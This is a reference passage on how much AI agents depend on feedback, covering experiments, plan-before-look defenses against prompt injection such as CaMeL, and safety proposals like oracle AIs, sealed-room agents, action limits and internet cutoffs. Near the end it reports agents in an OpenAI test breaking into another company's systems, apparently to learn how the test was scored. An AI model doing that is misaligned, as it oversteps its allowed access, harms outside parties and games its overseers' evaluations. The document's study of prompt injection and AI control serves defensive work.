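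Late feedback was no better than none. The agent completed 82.5 per cent of the tasks when each PyAether run returned its own output, 73.4 per cent when runs returned no output, and 73.0 per cent when each run returned the output of the previous one. Liu and colleagues also limited the number of runs, and success rose from 63.8 per cent with one run to 77.7 per cent with ten. The one-run figure is lower than the no-output figure, apparently because a tight limit left many attempts unfinished, so it is a poor measure of how much a single observation helps.

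Documentation and feedback could largely replace each other. With neither documentation nor the ability to run scripts, the same model completed 19.7 per cent of the tasks. Giving it documentation and notes from earlier experiments on the software, but no ability to run scripts, raised this to 68.6 per cent. Letting it run scripts with full output but no documentation raised it to 66.2 per cent, and giving it both raised it to 76.5 per cent. Without documentation, the agent often queried the running software instead. In PyAether, it did so in 87 per cent of its attempts, compared with 49 per cent when it had documentation. The agent in the table always had documentation, which is one reason its performance fell so little when it received no feedback.

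### Playing Chinese chess without seeing the board

*Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (Chai, Peng and Xiong, 2026) introduced XiangqiBench, a test made up of 119 Chinese chess endgames in which the side to move can force checkmate. Twelve language models each played every endgame against a strong chess program, three times under two sets of conditions.

In the *sighted* condition, the model received the board and a list of legal moves after every move. It could also try a line of play on a copy of the board, supplying the opponent's replies itself. In the *restricted* condition, the model saw the board once, at the start. After that it received only the moves, captures, checks and remaining pieces, and had to keep track of the position. Average success fell from 4.15 to 1.82 per cent. The success rate of the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 22.1 to 14.0 per cent.

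Much of this fall came from an error in the instructions for the restricted condition, not from the missing board. The instructions described the standard opening position, although the games began from endgames. Of the illegal first moves in that condition, 70.5 per cent would have been legal from the standard opening, compared with 2.6 per cent in the sighted condition. Two models forfeited more than 300 of their 357 restricted games before making a single legal move. A software fault also caused the reports in both conditions to list every move as not giving check. A model that could see the board could notice this error more easily.

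Chai and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with correct reports of check and the same basic instructions throughout. They tested each of the two strongest models on about twenty positions that it had won at least once when sighted. The commands in the table let a model ask for the board or the legal moves and try out lines of play.

| What the model had | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
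| Board after every move, and commands | 48.3% | 39.7% |
| Board after every move, no commands | 33.3% | 25.4% |
| Commands only | 35.0% | 34.9% |
| Neither | 41.7% | 38.1% |
| Original restricted condition | 20.0% | 9.5% |

Removing both the board and the commands lowered Gemini's score by 6.7 points and GPT-5.5's by 1.6 points, and either difference could be due to chance. The original restricted condition lowered scores far more on the same positions, so most of its effect came from the faulty instructions and reports. Oddly, models with neither aid did better than models with only one, but each figure is based on about sixty games, too few to say whether that pattern is real.

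The small loss makes sense because a careful player could work out the board from what the model already had: the starting position and every later move, including the opponent's. The experiment mainly tested whether a model could track the game correctly, which is different from acting without feedback.

A model that really played blind would not learn the opponent's replies, and some of the sighted games suggest how hard that would be. In 1,677 cases, a model tried out a legal line on the copied board and then played the line's first move for real. The opponent's reply differed from the predicted one 49.3 per cent of the time. A typical endgame in the set takes five moves to win, with four replies in between. If a model had to predict all four replies and was right half the time on each, it would get them all right in about one game in sixteen. This is a rough estimate, because some replies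 are forced and some winning moves work against several replies.

### Listening for a tiger

Sometimes an agent cannot work out the fact it needs. In the Tiger problem, a standard test of decisions under uncertainty, a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and opening the other door earns 10. The agent can also listen, which loses one point and correctly indicates the tiger's door 85 per cent of the time.

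In *Belief-State Engine*, Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026) had a separate program calculate the probability that the tiger was behind each door. GPT-4o saw only these probabilities and chose what to do. It opened the right door in 21 of 25 games. In another 25 games, the program ignored the results of listening, so the probabilities stayed at 50–50. GPT-4o then opened the right door once, and in 23 games it was still listening when time ran out.

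An agent that can't learn anything should keep the doors shut, so the fall from 84 to 4 per cent need not mean that the model's reasoning broke down. Opening a door at random loses 45 points on average, while listening for all 20 turns loses about 13, after the scoring's 5 per cent discount per turn. Without working observations, the model's average score was −16.1, not far from the best a blind player could do. With working observations, the average was −9.2, because the few wrong doors lost so many points, and in a separate set of 40 games it was +3.1.

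A high success rate can also overstate how well an agent performed. A version of GPT-4o that listened once and acted on that noisy reading found the right door in 80 per cent of 40 games, but its average score was −12, about the same as never opening a door.

### Errors over many steps

The household tasks in *Inhabitant* (Zhang, Liu and Xiao, 2026) create many more opportunities for small errors. A language model controls a simulated person who has to do things such as pick up a toy and throw it into a basket. The model specifies each movement with a description and target positions for parts of the body. A separate program generates the movement, and a simulator works out what happens to the body and the objects. A hand can easily stop a few centimetres short of the toy.

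Zhang and colleagues ran 20 tasks under three conditions, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model each time:

| Condition | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Sees each result and can retry before continuing | 95% |
| Sees each result, but every attempt counts | 75% |
| Specifies every movement in advance | 0% |

The simulator let the model undo a failed movement, which it couldn't do in a real household, so the middle row is a better guide to how much feedback can help outside a simulation. The model in the last row had the position of everything at the start but couldn't predict exactly where each movement would leave the body, so every later movement began from a slightly wrong place. It also made only two calls on average, compared with 47 in the first row, so it had fewer chances to reason as well as no feedback. A true success rate of up to about 14 per cent could still produce no successes in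 20 tasks.

Partial feedback preserved most of the performance. When Zhang and colleagues removed the distance measurements but kept the images and a signal for task completion, the model still finished 85 per cent of the tasks. It needed about 50 per cent more attempts and bumped into things nearly twice as often, since the images showed that a hand had missed but not by how much. When they also removed the completion signal, success fell to 70 per cent, typically because the model stopped before the task was done.

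Longer tasks are harder to complete because each step is another chance to fail. If an agent gets each step right with probability p and one error ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent per step, it completes ten steps 90 per cent of the time but a hundred steps only 37 per cent of the time. An agent with the same error rate that notices and repairs nine errors in ten fails at one step in a thousand, so it completes a hundred steps 90 per cent of the time.

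Feedback gives that protection only if errors can be repaired. The sighted players in XiangqiBench saw the whole board after every move, yet their average success still fell steeply with the length of the win:

| Moves needed to force checkmate | Average success |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11.1% |
| 4 | 6.1% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 6 | 1.8% |

Each extra move cut success roughly in half. A constant 48 per cent chance of getting each move right would give success rates of 11.1, 5.3, 2.5 and 1.2 per cent, close to the actual results. Chai and colleagues caution that errors at different moves aren't independent and that each model's wins cluster on particular positions. But one wrong move in these endgames often loses at once. The players' first move matched the chess program's choice in 26.1 per cent of sighted games, and they won only 13.9 per cent of those.

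The household tasks show the opposite pattern when the model is strong and can retry. Across the full set of 75 tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed every task with one, two or three goals except one, which was in a group that also required a particular posture. A weaker model, GLM-5.3-Flash, had the same feedback and chance to retry, but completed 80 per cent of the tasks with one goal, 10 per cent of those with two and none of those with three.

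*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that error recovery and coherence over long tasks come from the software that returns observations to the model, not from the model itself. The complete failure of the advance plans partly supports this, since no model can correct an error it cannot detect. But the two household models used identical software, and after a missed grasp the stronger model's next attempt succeeded twice as often as the weaker one's. Recovery also varied between models in Chinese chess. In the restricted condition, the four strongest models recovered from at least 88 per cent of their rejected moves, while the two weakest recovered from fewer than 5 per cent.

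### What made feedback matter

The experiments differ in too many ways for an exact ranking, but the size of the loss follows how well the agent could have predicted the missing information:

| Task | What the agent had to do without | Success with it | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program repair, commercial agents | Test results, many of them predictable from the code | 70% | 69% |
| Chinese chess, Gemini and GPT-5.5 | A board that the reported moves determine, and commands | 48% and 40% | 42% and 38% |
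| Chip-design scripts | Undocumented behaviour and the current state of the design | 77% | 69% |
| Tiger | The only evidence about which door is safe | 84% | 4% |
| Household tasks | The positions of the body and objects after each movement | 95% | 0% |

How much feedback helps an agent depends on more than whether the agent could have predicted it. An agent may be unable to predict a test result and still gain nothing from it, if the test checks the wrong behaviour. The precision a task demands also matters. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing system called GEMS, which submits a single plan and never sees the outcome, and ran it on all 75 household tasks. It missed most of its grasps, which need the hand to be within ten centimetres of the object. The five tasks it completed allowed more error, such as kicking or throwing something into a general area.

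## Testing language-model agents that must plan before they look

Most language-model agents choose one action, read the result and then choose the next. A designer can instead have the model write its whole plan before acting. This never worked in the household tasks, but looking up facts or sending e-mail is more predictable. Several studies from 2026 measured how well full plans work on such tasks.

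### Full plans against single steps

An agent with access to a database needs four steps to answer the question "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" It looks up Google, looks up Instagram, finds Instagram's parent company and compares the two companies' employee counts. A model can write all four steps in advance without knowing who owns Instagram. It refers to the owner as the result of an earlier step, and the software fills in the name when the plan runs.

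Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared two agents on 3,044 questions of this kind in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* About two-thirds of the questions required queries to a structured database, and the rest required searches of Wikipedia. One agent chose each tool call after reading all the earlier results. The other wrote a full plan and saw results only if a call returned nothing valid, in which case it wrote a new plan for the remaining steps. The table gives the average accuracy of four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash) on each set of questions. The last column shows how much more text the step-by-step agent read.

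| Question set | Full plan | Step by step | Input tokens, relative to full plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 86.2% | 85.9% | 3.6 times |
| GrailQA | 77.4% | 73.5% | 2.4 times |
| WebQSP | 77.9% | 76.8% | 3.4 times |
| GraphQ | 65.2% | 60.3% | 2.0 times |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 56.0% | 58.3% | 1.7 times |

The step-by-step agent reads more because each new call to the model repeats the instructions, the tool descriptions and the history so far.

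The gaps on GrailQA and GraphQ come almost entirely from Gemini-3-Flash, which scored 15 and 17 points lower when it worked step by step than when it wrote full plans. Working step by step, it repeated a call with identical arguments in 29 and 36 per cent of questions on those two sets, compared with at most 2 per cent with full plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that a model is more likely to change its approach when it has to rewrite its whole plan than when it only has to choose the next call. The other three models scored within a few points under both methods, except that Qwen scored 9.8 points higher step by step on the Wikipedia questions.

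An agent with a full plan could still replan after a failure. Otani and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found full plans brittle because the agents in those studies had no way to recover. They also made the tools less forgiving, so that more calls failed and the agents had to replan more often. Accuracy then fell by an average of 3.5 points with full plans and 4.9 points when the agent planned step by step. Knowing when a call had failed therefore seems to have been enough feedback for these questions. It would not help if a search returned a plausible but wrong answer, because the agent would continue with its plan.

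### Agents that may look but rarely do

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that language models did much worse when they could observe than when they wrote full plans in advance, even though free observations can't lower the best result an agent could achieve. The study's 40 solvable puzzles involved jobs such as stacking blocks, routing parcels and moving hospital patients between beds. GPT-4o, when instructed to reason first, was the best planner and solved 77.5 per cent of them with complete plans. When it acted one step at a time and could ask for the current state at any time, its best result was 40 per cent. Each of the other three models did at most half as well step by step as with full plans.

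The agents checked the state before only 7.3 per cent of their actions. They never checked it in 58 per cent of the runs in which they took any action. This explains why they gained so little from being able to look, but not why they did worse than planners that couldn't look. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think the agents committed to individual actions before they had a complete plan.

The result supports planning ahead more strongly than it counts against observation. Nothing in these puzzles was hidden or random, so observation could only correct an agent's own mistakes about the state. A run also ended at the first impossible action, so the agent could not learn from an error message. The models were older ones without training in long reasoning.

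### Planning through unknown rooms

A full plan is riskier when the planner lacks facts it needs. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, told models which of nine rooms held a coin, but not how the rooms were connected. A *conservative* agent planned only through connections it had seen, and extended its route as it discovered more. An *aggressive* agent guessed the missing connections, wrote a complete route to the coin and replanned only when a move proved impossible. Some aggressive agents also received statistics, such as room 2 being directly east of room 1 in 86 per cent of floor plans.

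Nearly every agent found the coin in the end, but at different costs. These are averages over three models and 100 floor plans:

| Agent | Failed attempts per problem | Calls to the model per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.04 | 4.4 |
| Aggressive, no statistics | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Aggressive, with statistics | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Guessing without statistics saved about one call in eight and caused nearly three failed attempts per problem. Guessing with them saved about two calls in five. This second comparison unfairly favors the aggressive agents, because the conservative ones never received the statistics. The statistics were also accurate, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the same floor plans. The models treated them almost as facts, so misleading statistics could have caused many more failures.

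The study also shows how much replanning can help. One comparison program, which contained no language model, filled in the missing connections by a fixed rule and planned a route through the resulting map. Its first route reached the coin on 3 of the 100 floor plans, but it solved all 100 when it could replan after each impossible move.

A failed attempt in this game does no harm, because the agent stays where it is and tries again. Huang and colleagues recommend full plans where background knowledge is reliable and failures have minor consequences, as on a familiar website, and conservative plans where a mistake could have serious consequences, as in a laboratory procedure. Language-model agents that began with full plans and switched to conservative ones after a set number of failures often gained some benefits of both.

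### Keeping untrusted text from the planner

In all these experiments the planner could eventually see what had happened. Some designers now prevent that on purpose, for security. An assistant that reads e-mail or web pages may come across instructions that someone wrote for it, and a language model can mistake them for its user's. Researchers call this *prompt injection*. Training a model to ignore such instructions makes it less likely to obey them, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, therefore propose designs in which outside text cannot trigger harmful actions even if a model would obey it. Several rely on a planner that commits to a plan before reading the text.

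Their example is a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". An ordinary agent would open the calendar, read the entries and then decide what to do. Under *plan-then-execute*, it works in a different order:

1. The model reads the request and writes a fixed list of tool calls: read today's calendar, then send an e-mail to John Doe's address.
2. Software makes the first call and fetches the calendar entries.
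3. The model uses the entries to write the message, and the software sends it to the address on the list. It refuses any call that the list doesn't contain.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) defines agents that plan before they look as those whose plan a trusted planner fixes before they read any untrusted content. If the plan is to read a calendar and then message a particular person, nothing in the calendar can add a tool call or change the recipient, although it can still affect what the message says.

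CaMeL, a system that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the list with a computer program and divides the work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how the parts fit together. For the same request, CaMeL would proceed as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short Python program and sees nothing from the calendar.
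2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the calendar entries and stores them under a name such as x. The planning model can refer to x in its program but never learns what x contains.
3. The program hands x to a second model, with an instruction to turn the entries into a readable schedule. This *quarantined* model has no tools, so it can only return text.
4. The interpreter checks where that text came from and whether the security rules allow John Doe to receive it. If they do, it sends the e-mail.

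Both designs struggle when the user's request doesn't determine the actions. If the user had asked the assistant to do whatever today's calendar entries required, the planner could not have listed the right tool calls, because they would depend on text it isn't allowed to read. Some systems also withdraw risky tools as soon as the agent has read something untrusted. Dongol notes that if the sending tool is withdrawn, the agent can't complete a task that requires sending a reply after reading an e-mail. An agent that can take no action would pass the same security test, so designers have to measure task completion separately.

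### How many tasks CaMeL loses

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured how CaMeL affects task success on AssetOpsBench, in which a coordinating agent passes questions about industrial equipment to four specialist agents. In one task, the agents must identify which sensors on a particular cooling unit are relevant to an overheating compressor. Five models attempted 112 tasks with and without CaMeL. Protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. A stricter version, which also keeps untrusted text out of the instructions that agents send one another, lowered success by a further 3.2 points on average across the five models.

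Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off the security rules in step 4, so the losses came from the way CaMeL plans. Most failures occurred because the planner had fixed its program before seeing any data. Sometimes a result showed that another action was needed. An ordinary agent could have added it, but CaMeL could follow only the paths already in its program. In other cases a specialist had no data for the dates requested and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as if it had received the data it requested.

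The planner also needed better documentation. A CaMeL planner must write code to process a tool's output before the tool has run, so it can't learn the output's format by looking at it, as an ordinary agent can. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output format to every tool. Documentation also made up for much of the missing feedback in the chip-design experiments.

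Security rules are a separate reason that agents fail tasks. In tests reported in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed only 18 of 48 tasks with its rules switched on, because they forbade steps that many tasks needed. Randori, a rival design that always enforces its own rules, completed about twice as many, roughly matching CaMeL with its rules off. Much of the loss in that test therefore came from the strictness of CaMeL's rules, which a designer can change without letting the planner see more.

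### Plans for a screen the planner cannot see

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to agents that operate a computer, which seem much less suited to it because they normally look at the screen before every click. The paper evaluates this extension on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks such as editing a document or changing a browser's settings.

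The planning model writes the entire program without seeing the screen. Foerster and colleagues instruct it to build its programs from a repeated routine called "observe, verify, act". The program first calls a vision model to describe the screen. Another model then answers a yes-or-no question about the description, such as whether a website's cookie banner is visible. If the answer is yes, the program takes a branch that closes the banner, and otherwise it goes straight to the next step.

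The resulting plans were far longer than CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, a benchmark of simpler office tasks such as handling e-mail and calendars:

| Average per plan | Office tasks | Computer tasks, basic instructions | Computer tasks, observe–verify–act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Lines of code | 52 | 72 | 213 |

Office tools return results in a known format, so the planner can list the possible cases and needs few checks. A screen can vary in many more ways. When the plan is written, there is no way to tell which program will be open, whether a pop-up will cover the button the agent needs or whether the last click will have worked. Each state the planner anticipates usually needs its own check and fallback. About half the steps in these plans were fallbacks that did not run on a given attempt.

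The longer plans, with their extra branches, solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, while plans written with basic instructions solved 11.

Foerster and colleagues report that the protected system kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of a leading model. They measured this on 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without protection. The protected version solved 31 of them (28 per cent) on its first attempt and 62 (57 per cent) at least once in five attempts. The higher figure is useful only if something can recognise which attempt succeeded, so 28 per cent is the fairer comparison with a single unprotected run. Even that comparison is somewhat unfair to the protected version, because it leaves out any tasks that only the protected version could solve.

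A small model, UI-TARS, lost much less performance. It solved about 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically without protection. When a protected planner directed it, it solved 51 on the first attempt and 77 within three. Its loss was smaller because it started with a lower score and gained a more capable planner. On the set of 60 tasks, three very different models for handling the screen solved 39, 40 and 41 within five attempts, so success depended mainly on the planner. Weaker planners tended to leave out fallbacks for unexpected screens.

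Foerster and colleagues also adapted Fides, a design that calls the planner before every action but hides the results of earlier actions from it. It solved 20 of the 60 tasks on the first attempt and 40 within five, compared with 25 and 39 for the CaMeL version. Fides used about 30 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL used about twice as many. Choosing one action at a time brought no clear benefit when the planner received no new information between actions.

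### From a fixed plan to a full policy

CaMeL's planner is open-loop because it receives no feedback, but the system as a whole is closed-loop. A vision model processes the screen in the planner's place, and the interpreter uses its output to choose a branch. A conformant plan, by contrast, doesn't require any part of the system to observe the world while the plan runs.

Relying on the helper's report also limits the protection, because what is on the screen can influence which branch runs, and a mistaken report can make the program run the wrong one. But whatever the helper reports, the program can only take actions that the planner included in a branch.

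Designs for the schedule request can therefore give observations anywhere from no influence to complete influence over what happens:

| Design | What happens with the schedule request | What the planner gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan with fixed contents | Sends John Doe a message written in advance | Any use of the calendar |
| Fixed tool calls, contents filled in later | Reads the calendar and sends him the entries | Any change of action, even if the calendar is empty |
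| Contingent plan | Sends the entries, or tells the user if there are none | Responses to cases that have no branch |
| Full plan, with replanning after a failure | Sends the entries, and makes a new plan if the calendar won't open | Responses to surprises that don't make a call fail |
| Full policy, carried out step by step | Reads the calendar, then decides what to do | Nothing, though it may still respond badly |

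A *full policy* specifies an action for every possible history of observations. A planner could in principle write one in advance, as a contingent plan with a branch for everything that might happen, and would lose nothing by never looking. But such a plan soon becomes too large, since twenty yes-or-no checks have more than a million possible combinations of answers. A program can treat many combinations alike, for instance by using one routine for every cookie banner, but the planner still has to anticipate cookie banners. A step-by-step agent has an easier job because it only has to decide what to do in the situation that arises.

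A planner that cannot look therefore cannot respond to what it did not foresee. Better planners foresee more, which may be why CaMeL lowered the success of the strongest models least. A planner can also add a final branch to its program that stops and asks the user when no other branch fits. This prevents some mistakes but doesn't complete the task. It also works only if one of the program's checks detects the problem, and the program that received data for the wrong dates had no such check.

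A designer could recover more of the lost ability by letting the quarantined model choose actions when something unexpected happens. But the text it reads could then redirect it, which is the risk the design was meant to remove.

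## Judging whether withholding feedback restricts an AI system

CaMeL keeps information from its planner so that outsiders can't redirect the planner. Some people who worry about powerful AI systems would withhold feedback to limit what a system can do even if its own goals are harmful.

### Keeping people in the loop

One argument for the restriction comes from control theory. An open-loop system gets better at its task only if someone looks at the results and improves it. Each time, that person can decide whether the system should become more capable, or keep running at all. A closed-loop system may improve without anyone's involvement. Supporters of this argument would therefore restrict systems that can change their own behaviour without a training process that involves people.

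The argument is mainly about learning between attempts, not feedback during a task. A thermostat gets constant feedback but never becomes better at heating a room. A general rule against closed loops would cover thermostats, autopilots and self-driving cars, most of which are unrelated to the danger.

A system can also improve without any results from the outside world. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned within hours to play chess better than any human. This took little more than a description of the game and enough computing power, because playing against itself gave the program all the feedback it needed.

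An open-loop system can create a closed-loop one. CaMeL's planner, for example, writes a program that checks the screen, and once someone runs that program, no person is in the loop.

How much usefulness a system loses without feedback depends on the task, so the usual objection, that withholding feedback makes a system safe by making it useless, applies more to some tasks than others. Without feedback, Claude Opus 5.5 completed none of its household tasks, but commercial agents repaired almost as many programs when they couldn't run them as when they could. Where the restriction barely reduces usefulness, it may also provide little protection, because an agent that can repair a program without running it can probably write a harmful one the same way.

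Withholding feedback is worthwhile only if harmful plans need feedback more than useful work does. There is some reason to think they do. People try to stop a plan that is hurting them, so an AI system carrying it out has to adapt to their reactions, whereas nobody is trying to make a bridge design fail. This reasoning doesn't apply to harms that need only one output, such as instructions for a weapon that somebody else will build.

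### Systems that only answer questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines an "Oracle AI" that acts on the world only by answering questions, and finds that even this narrow design raises considerable difficulties. When people try an answer and report back, they give the oracle feedback. This is true even if it has no memory of the first conversation, because the report contains the information it needs.

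If such reports contain k bits in total, they can multiply the system's chance of success by at most 2^k, because a blind system could guess all the reports in advance and act on its guess, which would be right one time in 2^k. If the best blind policy would succeed one time in a million, ten yes-or-no reports could raise the system's chance to about one in a thousand at most, and twenty could be enough to make success certain. A rule that allowed only a few yes-or-no reports would therefore give real protection against goals that a blind system is very unlikely to reach, but letting people type whole sentences would give very little, since one sentence can easily contain more than twenty bits.

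Reports don't have to be frequent either, since one yes-or-no report a day can keep errors within limits if they less than double each day. Some information may arrive without anyone sending it. For example, a program can often infer that other programs are using the same machine by measuring how long its own calculations take. No physical system is perfectly open-loop, though engineers can build systems that ignore weak signals. A small leak usually matters little, but a few bits can be decisive if they are the right ones, as in the 50-bit password example.

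Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, leave feedback in place and try to remove the system's reason for influencing the outside world. Their theoretical agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It works as follows:

1. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1.
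2. The agent chooses its text to earn as much reward as possible in the current episode, and gives no weight to later episodes.
3. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets zero for all the remaining steps.

Anything the operator does outside comes too late to change the rewards for that episode, so the agent gains nothing by persuading the operator to act there.

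Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes chooses its actions. They also argue, under a further assumption, that in the long run it probably has no incentive to seek outside power. Nobody could build BoMAI as described, because it has to compare an enormous number of models of the whole world.

BoMAI gets a great deal of feedback. An operator could type in data about cancer, and Cohen and colleagues expect that the agent could then propose groundbreaking research. The operator could also leave, try the proposal and type in the results during the next episode. The design's safety depends on the agent's short-sighted goal. If training produced an agent with longer-term goals, it would still have a person to talk to and a stream of information about the world while in the sealed room.

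### Whether thought can replace experiments

Narayanan and Kapoor think that the outside world limits how fast AI systems can become useful, however clever they are. Self-driving cars improved through a cycle like AlphaZero's, in which better driving produced better data, which improved the driving further. This took more than two decades, compared with a few hours for AlphaZero, because developers couldn't safely put many more cars on the road at each round. New knowledge in medicine or economics often requires experiments on people, and the risk of harm limits how quickly researchers may run them. Much of the knowledge in an organisation is also unwritten, so a system can't learn it by reading.

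If this is right, a system without feedback would make little progress in such fields. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Cotra suggests that skills learned from games, code and simulations might carry over to messier tasks. Narayanan agrees that this, or a truly convincing simulation of the real task, would be evidence against the speed limit. The reply *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that real-world use lags behind ability, but says that Narayanan and Kapoor understate AI's impact.

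The best-known argument that thought can replace observation is a short story, Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008). Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and over a month and a half the people of Earth receive about 4.2 million bits, which form a picture. They have ten years to study it before the next one arrives. After a few more pictures, they understand the physics of the world that sent them well enough to predict the next one. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

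He accepts that, on average, one more bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. But this limit is generous, since twenty bits can single out one possibility in a million and a webcam frame may contain millions of bits.

The story's characters depend on observation more than its moral suggests. They have two leading theories after the first picture, and reject one only when the second picture arrives. After the third, they have to make a major change to the remaining theory. They also don't act on the other world until they can send messages to it, get into its computer network and read about its experiments.

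The physicist who blogs as titotal argues that three frames of an apple wouldn't support even Newton's theory of gravity. Two apples in a video would fall side by side, not towards each other, which seems to suggest that masses don't attract. The right explanation requires an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture. A simpler explanation would be that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship.

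The apples do attract each other, but very weakly. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 2.7 trillionths of a newton, which would move each apple about 1.3 billionths of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal gives about a tenth of this distance because of an arithmetic slip that doesn't affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. Watching more videos might not help, because two apples also change the flow of air between them, which could draw them together in a way that looks the same as gravity on video.

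Titotal answers a stronger claim than the one in Yudkowsky's story. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would have general relativity in mind as a hypothesis, not that it would know the theory was true. He may well be right, but a system with the true theory on a long list of hypotheses still doesn't know which one to act on.

Computation cannot replace measurement when two different worlds would look exactly the same. For example, if gravity were half as strong and the Earth, the Sun and the planets were all twice as heavy, apples would fall and planets would move as they do now. Even a perfect reasoner with a complete record of those movements couldn't tell which world it was in. Newton guessed from the density of ordinary rock that the Earth as a whole was five or six times as dense as water. Henry Cavendish settled the question in 1798 with an experiment that titotal also cites.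 He used a delicate balance, shielded from draughts, to measure the pull of lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, and found that the Earth was about five and a half times as dense as water.

Newton's guess was good, so prior knowledge can accomplish a lot. A language model doesn't need to guess, because Cavendish's result was in its training data. Much of what such a model can do without observing comes from observations that people made and wrote down. Those records don't help with facts that nobody has measured yet, such as whether a new drug damages the liver, or with facts that changed last week.

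### Limiting how long an agent may act

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, Osogami (2025) proposes a limit on how many actions an agent may take before a person has to step in. A developer would list the actions available to the agent, propose a limit of T actions in a row, and submit evidence that shorter sequences are safe. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very little risk, the regulator could allow T.

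Under this proposal, the agent keeps all its feedback, but the regulator does not observe the state of the world, because Osogami thinks nobody could list or monitor all the conditions that might lead to a catastrophe. A permitted sequence must therefore be safe from any normal starting state, much as a conformant plan must succeed from every possible starting state.

The proposal assumes that one more action makes little difference, which is not always true. On a lock with a six-digit code, any five key presses are harmless, but the sixth may open the door. Osogami acknowledges that length doesn't measure risk directly, and argues only that longer sequences make more outcomes possible, including dangerous ones. The limit also does little to restrict an agent if one action can start a program that makes a thousand calls to other systems. Osogami suggests counting the actions that affect the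 outside world, and says that an agent isn't ready for use if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to check.

Limiting how many actions an agent can take and withholding feedback restrict different abilities. For example, suppose an agent has to find a hidden number between 1 and 1,023. If it learns after each guess whether the number is higher or lower, it can always succeed within ten guesses by halving the range each time. A blind agent with ten guesses succeeds about 1 per cent of the time. But if wrong guesses do no harm and the number of guesses is unlimited, the blind agent can also always succeed, by trying every number. To make success unlikely, a designer would have to limit both the guesses and the feedback.

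### Cutting off the internet

In October 2026, OpenAI said it would stop its frontier models from using the internet during training, after what *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) describes as a series of incidents. The models use a stored copy of the web instead, according to *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* (Kitson, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists sandboxes (closed computing environments) as its protection during research. Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October.

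These measures cut contact with the outside world but leave most feedback in place. A model in a sandbox can still search the stored pages, run programs, read error messages and try again. It can't change anything on a live website or see information newer than those pages.

Proposals that sound alike can therefore leave a system with very different amounts of feedback:

| Restriction | What the system can learn while it works | What it can affect |
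|---|---|---|
| Answers questions, and nobody reports back | Nothing | Whatever its readers do with the answers |
| Works in a sealed room with an operator | Whatever the operator types | The operator, and the outside world once the door opens |
| May take only T actions in a row | Everything its tools and sensors report | Whatever T actions can reach |
| Uses a stored copy of the web | The stored pages and the results of its own programs | Only the sandbox, if the sandbox holds |

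An agent may also look for feedback it lacks. During an OpenAI test, agents broke into another company's systems, and the independent evaluator METR found in August 2026 that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

### A single plan in a well-understood setting

The questions at the start of this reference lead to different verdicts in different settings. For example, an AI system might write a program for a milling machine to cut 500 aluminium brackets overnight. The system knows the metal, the machine and the shape of the bracket, but it will not see the work or be told how it went.

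The system can make a plan that is nearly certain to work, because clamps hold every block in the same position and it can test the cutting path in a simulator first. It therefore has little need to consider gambles. Errors also grow slowly and predictably. If the cutter wears down by 0.0002 millimetres per bracket and the brackets can be up to 0.05 millimetres out, the program can call for a new cutter after every 250 brackets. The machine also uses feedback that the system doesn't receive, from sensors in its motors that keep the cutter on the programmed path.

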